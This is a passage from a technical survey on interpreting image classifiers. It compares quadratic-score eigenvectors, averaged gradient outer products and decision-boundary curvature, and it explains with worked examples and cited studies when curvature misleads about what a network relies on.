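In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers whose class scores are exactly quadratic in the input. Their networks use a bilinear layer, which computes pairs of weighted sums of its input and multiplies the two sums in each pair. With one such layer and no constant terms, each class score has the form xᵀQx, where x is the input image. The matrix Q is computed from the weights alone, so finding its eigenvectors requires no images.

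Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors resembled strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the first two matched the top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the lower part. For pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors were local edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs. Networks trained separately had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

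Pearce and colleagues then removed all but a handful of eigenvectors for each digit, and accuracy fell by only about 0.01%. In a purely quadratic score, removing eigenvectors has the same effect as projecting the layer's input onto those that remain, so this is a retention test like that of Jetley and colleagues, carried out separately for each class. It shows that a few directions are enough, at least for digits.

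They also tested the method on a task with a known answer. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten "1" or its negative, with light and dark reversed. They found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target digit. Others had worked out the rule from a conventional network, but only with the training data and a hint.

The rule suits a quadratic analysis because it treats an image and its negative alike. The feature that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues planted distinguishes positive from negative values, so it would appear in the linear part. Even in the digit task, the network needed constant terms in its layer to set a threshold for "similar enough".

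The eigenvectors also explained some individual answers. One badly written "5" matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least. The positive eigenvalues and their eigenvectors alone would not have revealed this reason.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build attacks, which were fixed patterns added to the images. These patterns lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions did. In a network trained without added noise, some of the patterns used only pixels near the edge of the picture that were active in fewer than 1% of images. A large eigenvalue can therefore belong to a direction that hardly affects the network's answers on ordinary images.

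*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to a deeper network, with three stacked bilinear layers trained on photographs of house numbers. Each layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so the score can have degree eight and its Hessian is no longer constant. But the first two layers were mostly linear, so the researchers could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. They could also remove about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The network was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth.

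*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that networks with a modified quadratic function learn similar eigenvectors on digits and clothing, with a cosine of at least 0.95 for the most important ones. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), a study of language models, reports that the recovered subspace was stable but the individual directions were not. One would expect this from the example with 4a² + b².

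The main limitation is that few networks are quadratic. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that layers with other nonlinear functions have no such exact description, and that bilinear layers must be trained from scratch. The second claim may be too strong, because Pearce and colleagues gradually converted an existing language model with 1.1 billion parameters to bilinear layers by further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05. Nobody appears to have tried this with a large image classifier.

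### Slopes averaged over images

A third approach uses only gradients. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

C = E[∇F∇Fᵀ]

where E is the average over images. For a direction v of length one, vᵀCv is the average squared slope of the score difference along v. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the score is typically steepest, and engineers call the space they span the active subspace. The decomposition of DeepFool perturbations by Jetley and colleagues is a close relative.

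For a quadratic score, the relation to the Hessian is exact. The gradient is Hx + f, so if the images have an average of zero and covariance Σ,

C = HΣH + ffᵀ

The first term combines the second derivatives with the variation among real images, and the second adds the linear part. Curvature includes neither Σ nor f. The second term is why ranking by slope put x₃ first in the four-coordinate example.

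However, C no longer contains the signs of the second derivatives, and information about interactions can be lost too. For independent pixels with variance 1, F = x₁x₂ and F = ½x₁² + ½x₂² both give the identity matrix for C, although the pixels interact only in the first function. C shows that both pixels matter, but the Hessian is needed to tell whether they interact, because its off-diagonal entries are nonzero only for the first function.

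Averaged slopes also come with a guarantee that curvature lacks. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a theorem about replacing a function with its average over the discarded directions. The mean squared error is at most a constant times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. If that sum is zero, the function does not depend on those directions. However, the theorem does not bound the number of labels that change.

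Cui and colleagues applied the method to the internal layers of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. In layers with up to tens of thousands of units, a few dozen directions accounted for 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues. They also built universal perturbations by repeatedly stepping along the leading direction, and reported success rates around 20% higher than existing methods. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. had found that random vectors from a curved subspace worked better than ones from a subspace of normals. The later result from Cui and colleagues suggests that slopes can be very effective when an attacker selects a direction instead of drawing one at random.

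In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) tested averaged slopes by adding a small star to the corner of 1,000 photographs, gold for trucks and black for planes. The matrix C of the trained network picked out the star, which covered less than 1% of the picture.

They then used the method on a network that recognised lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy. The largest slopes were around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.22 points. This is strong evidence that the network relied on the eye region, because the replacement test confirmed a surprising result that the measure gave on natural images. However, the test concerned groups of pixels, and the network was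 fully connected, unlike most image classifiers.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed that training makes each layer's weight matrix W satisfy WᵀW ∝ C, where C is computed from gradients with respect to that layer's input. In four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between WᵀW and C was at least 0.97 for the first layer. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which the two matrices are almost uncorrelated, so the proposal does not hold in general. This counterexample is a problem for the theory of how networks learn, but C still measures the trained network's slopes correctly.

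Slopes can miss a direction when the score levels off. Suppose F = tanh(10x₁) and every image has x₁ = 1 or x₁ = −1. The classification depends entirely on x₁, but the slope at every image is below one ten-millionth. The margin along x₁ is 1, so measuring the distance to the boundary would easily find the direction. Second derivatives at the images are also nearly zero. For this reason, *H-Sets* (2026) uses the Hessian of an image classifier to detect which pixels interact, but not to score how important the interactions are.

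The table compares the measures as ways of finding the directions a network relies on.

| Measure | Needs | Detects | Overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary curvature | boundary points and second derivatives | directions in which the boundary bends, and which way | normals, flat boundaries that cross, variation among images |
| Margin along chosen directions | a list of directions and a boundary search | nearby boundaries, flat or curved | features that the list blurs together, variation among images |
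| Eigenvectors of a quadratic score | a network with quadratic scores | interactions between pixels, with their sign | the linear part, variation among images |
| Average gradient outer product | gradients at many images | directions that are steep at real images | signs, some interactions, scores that have levelled off |

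## When does curvature mislead about what a network relies on?

A network can rely heavily on a direction along which its decision boundary is flat, and the boundary can curve sharply along a direction in which photographs hardly vary. Simple formulas show how these mismatches arise. How often they occur in trained networks is less clear, because few published studies tested for them.

### A flat boundary

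If F = 1 − x₃, the answer depends entirely on x₃, but the decision boundary is flat, so every direction has zero curvature and a ranking by curvature can't identify x₃. A linear classifier with ten classes relies on the nine dimensions spanned by the differences between its classes' weights, and the ranking can't identify those for the same reason.

A single perturbation can also change the labels of many images when the decision boundaries are flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied their theorem for flat boundaries to linear classifiers. If there are ten classes and every image has the same margin, some vector less than ten times as long as the margin changes the label of at least half of all images when it is either added or subtracted.

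In defence of curvature, trained networks are not linear, and Jetley and colleagues observed that directions with strong curvature near the average image also have steep scores over a wide interval around it. A score that is symmetric about the average image would explain this link. But they describe the curves as symmetric about some point s₀, which can lie elsewhere. Suppose the score along a direction is

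G(a) = ½k(a − s₀)²

and the images' components a have mean zero and standard deviation σ. The second derivative is k whatever s₀ is, but the typical slope is k√(σ² + s₀²). It equals kσ if s₀ is zero and about 10kσ if s₀ is 10σ. Two directions with equal curvature can therefore differ tenfold in slope, and the network uses the steeper one almost as a linear classifier would. Curvature is a good substitute for slope only where the point of symmetry lies among the images.

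### Zero curvature along each pixel

Now let two pixels interact:

F = 1 − x₃ + c·x₁x₂

At the boundary point (0, 0, 1), the gradient is (0, 0, −1), and the curvature along a tangent direction v is −2c·v₁v₂. The curvature is zero along x₁ and x₂, −c along the diagonal where the two pixels rise together, and +c along the diagonal where one rises and the other falls. With c = 0.5, this is the saddle from the four-coordinate example, rotated by 45 degrees.

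The network still depends on x₁. At (2, −2, 0), F is −1, so the network predicts the rival class. Setting x₁ to zero raises F to 1 and changes the prediction.

The remedy is to examine the whole vector Sv, where S is the projected and divided Hessian, as well as κ(v) = vᵀSv. Sv measures how the normal turns after a small step along v, while κ(v) measures only the component of that turn along v. For x₁, the normal turns entirely towards x₂, so κ is zero but Sv has length c. If Sv is zero, v has no second-order effect at that point, alone or in combination with any other tangent direction. Computing Sv takes no more work than computing κ(v).

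Principal directions with zero curvature always pass this stricter test because they are eigenvectors of S. Jetley and colleagues also took their flattest directions from the eigenvectors of the mean Hessian, so this kind of cancellation does not affect those directions. It can mislead anyone who picks a direction in advance, such as a single pixel or a striped pattern, and measures the curvature along it.

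### Curvature that changes sign with the context

A network may treat the same pattern as evidence for a class against one background and as evidence against it on another. Let x₄ be +1 for a bright background and −1 for a dark one, and let

F = 1 − x₃ − ¼x₄x₁²

At the boundary point reached by moving along x₃ from an image with x₁ = 0, the curvature along x₁ is +0.5 on bright backgrounds and −0.5 on dark ones. If the two backgrounds are equally common, the average curvature is zero. Yet for an image with x₁ = 3 and x₃ = 0, F is −1.25 on a bright background and 3.25 on a dark one. Deleting x₁ gives F = 1 on both backgrounds, which changes the network's answer on the bright one.

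In a random sample, the positive and negative curvatures along x₁ cancel only approximately. With 100 images, their average would typically be about 0.05 in size, so a direction with a steady curvature of only 0.1 would rank above x₁.

Averaging S² instead of S prevents the cancellation, because squaring removes the signs. In this example, the average of S² along x₁ is 0.25, and its square root recovers the curvature of 0.5. Averaging S² takes two Hessian-vector products per image instead of one. Fawzi and colleagues avoided the problem in their test on unseen images by taking the absolute value of each curvature before averaging. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged signed Hessians, as did Jetley and colleagues.

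Additive separability is the best argument for the signed average. If the score along a direction has the same shape in every image, the background cannot reverse its curvature. Jetley and colleagues found nearly constant shapes, but only along directions that their averaging had already selected. They note that their algorithm can find directions because separability makes them shared across images. Their plots would therefore not include a direction whose curvature changes sign with the background. This omission matters less because, in their retention test, the selected directions were enough to classify images well.

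### A different scale for the pixels

Curvature also depends on the units of each coordinate. Take

F = 1 − x₃ − ¼x₁² − (1/16)x₂²

At (0, 0, 1), the curvature is 0.5 along x₁ and 0.125 along x₂. Measuring the second coordinate in units four times as large, so that y₂ = x₂/4, changes the last term from −x₂²/16 to −y₂² and raises the curvature in that direction to 2. The second direction now has the higher curvature, although every image keeps its label. The boundary points closest to the origin also change. They are now at x₃ = 0.5 and y₂ = ±0.71, at a distance of 0.87 instead of 1.

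Stretching or rotating the coordinates turns tangent directions into tangent directions and preserves the sign of vᵀHv. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the number of positive, negative and zero principal curvatures at a boundary point stays the same. But the measured curvatures in flat directions are nearly zero, not exactly zero, so even the finding that most directions are flat depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

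Shifting the input coordinates by a constant does not affect curvature, because it leaves all derivatives unchanged. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, a 2017 paper, compared two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but maps that multiply each gradient by the pixel's value differed. Curvature would also be identical, but stretching the coordinates unequally would change it, even if the outputs stayed the same.

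Ordinary pixel values are a reasonable default because they all have the same range. But many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, and a measurement taken after that step has different units. *How Local Is Local Enough?* treats the rescaling as part of the network and gives every distance in gray levels, the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The same practice would make curvatures easier to compare.

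Whitening is a more ambitious choice. It rotates and stretches image space until pictures vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance of the images, the Hessian in whitened coordinates is

H_w = Σ^½ H Σ^½

For a quadratic score with no linear part, the average gradient outer product in these coordinates equals H_w², so ranking directions by slope gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the second derivative. In the example, suppose x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations of 1 and 4. Whitening then ranks x₂ first, which is right because its term has an average size of 1, compared with 0.25 for the x₁ term.

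However, distances in whitened space no longer correspond to visible changes. Steps of the same length may change brightness a lot along one pattern and very little along another, so whitened curvature is less useful for studying adversarial perturbations. Whitening also requires a reliable estimate of Σ, which is hard to get for large photographs because Σ has as many entries as the Hessian. None of the curvature studies reports a ranking in whitened coordinates.

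Changing how brightness is encoded can bend a flat boundary. Image files usually store roughly the square root of the amount of light. A classifier that is linear in the stored values, such as F = 1 − x₁ − x₂, has a flat boundary in those values. In terms of the light u, the same classifier is F = 1 − √u₁ − √u₂, and its boundary is curved.

### Small steps and large differences

Curvature describes the boundary near one point, whereas photographs differ from one another by large amounts. If

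F = 1 − x₃ − x₁⁴/16

then all curvatures at (0, 0, 1) are zero. An image at the origin nevertheless reaches the boundary after a step of 2 along x₁ in either direction, exactly as it did in the four-coordinate example, where the curvature along x₁ was 0.5.

In real networks, first derivatives predict the response accurately only over distances much smaller than those between unrelated photographs. In the ImageNet photographs that Jetley and colleagues used, pixel values typically differ from the average image by about 68 gray levels, so two unrelated photographs differ by about 96. *How Local Is Local Enough?* measured how far an image can be changed before the response of a network's internal representation differs by more than 10% from its first-derivative prediction. Along random directions, the median distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 gray levels across seven networks, so unrelated photographs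 are at least 300 times as far apart.

A departure from linearity does not by itself count against second derivatives, which exist to describe such departures. But the measurements suggest that a quadratic approximation fails quickly too. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives and q the second derivative of the representation along a direction v. If the response were quadratic, the average squared response to steps of length η along v and −v, divided by η², would be

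‖Jv‖² + ¼η²‖q‖²

This can't be smaller than the linear prediction, ‖Jv‖². But along the direction of greatest sensitivity, the measured response was below the linear prediction from the start. In four of the seven networks, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the median departure occurred at or below the smallest step tested, 0.0066 gray levels. Higher derivatives or creases must already matter at that scale. The study examined internal representations, not decision boundaries, but a score difference computed from such a representation could easily have the same problem.

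Training can make local derivatives informative over longer distances. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports training a Swin transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the loss gradient at unaltered photographs. Under an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 4 gray levels, its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 0% after normal training and 56.1% after adversarial training. The penalty also worked well on a ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function but barely improved one with ReLU. In a smooth network trained this way, the loss gradient at a photograph helps control the network's behavior several gray levels away, though that is still a small fraction of the distance between photographs.

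The most convincing evidence in favor of curvature comes from Jetley and colleagues, who traced how network scores change over long distances. Along the directions they selected, the scores kept rising or falling as expected from the curvature. Curvature can therefore be used to pick candidate directions, but one has to move images along them by realistic amounts to check whether the local shape continues.

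### Nearly equal curvatures

When two principal curvatures are equal, every direction in the plane of their principal directions has the same curvature, and a program returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair. Nearly equal curvatures cause almost the same trouble. Suppose the curvatures along x₁ and x₂ are 0.50 and 0.49. A different sample of images might add an interaction of 0.01 between them, so that this part of S becomes

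| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| x₂ | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The principal curvatures change only slightly, to 0.506 and 0.484, but the principal directions turn by 32 degrees. In general, the angle depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the gap between the two curvatures.

Small gaps between curvatures are likely in image classifiers. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, so copies of a pattern in neighbouring places should have similar curvatures. The eigenvectors could then be localised patches, long stripes or any other mixture of the copies. Individual eigenvectors are even less informative among the thousands of almost flat directions.

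The subspace that the directions span is more stable than the individual directions, and the main experiments depend mostly on subspaces. The random vectors that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used as universal perturbations did not depend on a particular basis, and neither did the projection QQᵀx in the retention test.

Taking the top directions from a list ranked by curvature gives a well-defined subspace only if there is a clear gap in curvature at the cutoff. If the 200th and 201st directions have nearly equal curvature, choosing between them is arbitrary. Fawzi and colleagues used the first 200 shared directions without reporting whether such a gap exists.

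### Patterns without names

Even a stable, strongly curved direction does not show which concept a network has learned. Jetley and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns are low-level structures with no clear semantic link to the classes they affect. The diamond stripes that make a network classify a deer as a frog, for example, do not look like any part of a frog.

Part of the reason is that a direction in image space is a fixed pattern in a fixed place, while most concepts can appear anywhere. Suppose a classifier looks for a bright dot in a row of ten dark pixels, using

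F = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀² − ½

Suppose a classifier scores a row of ten pixels by its total squared brightness minus ½. A blank row scores −½, and a dot of brightness 1 in any position scores +½. All ten eigenvalues of the Hessian are equal, so its eigenvectors could be ten single pixels or ten striped patterns. Neither set represents "a dot in any position". The classifier doesn't represent it either, since a brightness of 0.32 in every pixel also scores about +½. Total squared brightness just happens to identify dots among the pictures the classifier usually receives.

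Jetley and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about real networks, that they represent classes more simply than people assume. If so, the unfamiliar patterns accurately show what the network relies on and are not a defect of the method. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide some evidence that the network affects how such patterns look. They found that loss gradients looked like noise in ordinary ImageNet networks, but resembled the photographs and were concentrated on edges in networks trained adversarially or with the gradient penalty.

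An outline of a dog shows where the network is sensitive, but not whether it responds to fur, shape or the contrast with the background. Telling these apart requires changing each one separately in natural images and counting how often the network's answer changes, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did when they replaced lips and eyes.

### Explanation maps on curved surfaces

Curvature can also make other methods misleading, including explanation maps, which are meant to show how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. The simplest are saliency maps, which are computed from a gradient. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a barely visible change to a picture can produce almost any map without changing the network's answer.

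They chose pairs of ImageNet photographs at random and computed the explanation map of one. They then adjusted the other until its map matched, penalising any change in the network's output. Because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, they made the adjustments on a smoothed copy and tested the result on the original network, a VGG-16. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods. Every image kept its label, and the median change in output was around 0.001. Results were similar for three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

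The original and altered pictures lie on almost the same surface of constant output. The gradient is normal to that surface, so its direction can change only if the surface bends. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the unit normals at two points differ by at most the largest curvature in the region times the distance between the points along the surface. Perpendicular unit vectors differ by √2, so turning the gradient through a right angle within a distance of 0.1 requires a curvature of at least 14 somewhere.

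Replacing ReLU with a smooth function while computing the explanation map restored the original map, even for altered pictures. The original network still makes the predictions. Where the surface bends sharply, the gradient at one picture is therefore weak evidence of what the network relies on. Principal directions at a single boundary point may be equally fragile, because they depend on how that gradient changes. Measurements that combine many images should be harder to distort.

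### Class scores with arbitrary gradients

A network's class scores contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding any function g(x) to every class score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between scores. The gradient of each score can therefore be almost anything while the predictions stay the same.

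Suppose one class has the score 1 − x₃ and its rival has the score ¼x₁². Adding 100x₄ to both makes x₄ look like by far the most important coordinate in either score, although it doesn't affect which score is higher. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. Making the scores depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer radically changes the heatmap but leaves the output probabilities the same.

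Score differences escape the problem because the added function cancels:

(f_own + g) − (f_rival + g) = f_own − f_rival

Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves F unchanged, along with its gradient, its Hessian and the curvature of the boundary. It can change the score curves of Jetley and colleagues, because each curve follows a single class. They also plotted the highest rival score and the share of images that changed label, and the addition affects neither the gap between the scores nor the labels. Their claim of additive separability, however, is about single scores. Adding x₁x₂ to every score would destroy separability along x₁ without changing any prediction, so a test of the claim should use score differences.

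Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why ordinary networks have orderly gradients if training does not require them. They proposed that a class score partly reflects how likely a picture is among pictures of that class. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to strengthen this connection, its gradient maps became more informative, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. A pattern found in one class's score may therefore show what members of the class look like rather than what separates them from another class. For tests that delete pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording changes in probability or accuracy instead of the score.

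Using score differences does not prevent misleading results from changes to a network that affect only its outputs on unnatural images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that one can fix a function's values on a thin surface within a larger space and still freely choose its derivatives in directions that lead away from the surface. If natural images form such a surface, a network's derivatives in those directions may be unrelated to its answers on natural images.

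Curvature can be high along a direction that doesn't affect the network's answer on any real picture. Suppose a network classifies pictures by the sign of F = 1 − x₃, and x₁ is exactly zero in every real picture. Subtracting 50x₁² from F raises the boundary's curvature along x₁ at (0, 0, 1) from 0 to 100 without changing the answer on any real picture.

### Which networks have been measured

Researchers have computed every principal curvature only for networks that take very small images. For larger photographs, they have measured average curvature, drawn cross-sections of the boundary or used adversarial perturbations.

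| Work | Networks | Image width in pixels | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues, 2017 | LeNet, NiN | 32 | all principal curvatures |
| Fawzi and colleagues, 2017 | GoogLeNet, CaffeNet, VGG-19 | about 224 | mean curvature, computed at the image |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017 | LeNet, NiN | 32 | shared curved subspace |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017 | CaffeNet, VGG-16 | about 224 | cross-sections |
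| Jetley and colleagues, 2018 | LeNet, NiN, AlexNet, VGG | 28 or 32 | mean Hessian for each class |
| Jetley and colleagues, 2018 | AlexNet | 227 | DeepFool perturbations, no curvature |
| Paiton and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50, WideResNet-70, digit networks | 28 or 32 | principal curvatures at each boundary point |

All of these are convolutional networks, apart from some of the digit classifiers. No one appears to have published principal curvatures of the decision boundary in image space for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. Many transformers use smooth activation functions, so creases in the boundary would not prevent the measurement. Paiton and colleagues leave a large-scale comparison of architectures to future work.

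In papers on transformers, "curvature" usually refers to something other than the curvature of the decision boundary. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures how sharply the path of successive video frames turns inside a network. In standard vision transformers, the path was more curved at the output than in the original pixels. That path is not the decision boundary in image space, so this result does not show whether the boundary bends.

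*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) tracks a transformer's internal representation as the input image moves in a straight line. The representation can start near a decision boundary but follow a curve and reach the boundary much farther away. If the last layer is linear, this curve means the score difference can have large second derivatives along the line. The paper does not show which tangent directions are curved, whether images share them, or whether the transformer relies on them to classify photographs.
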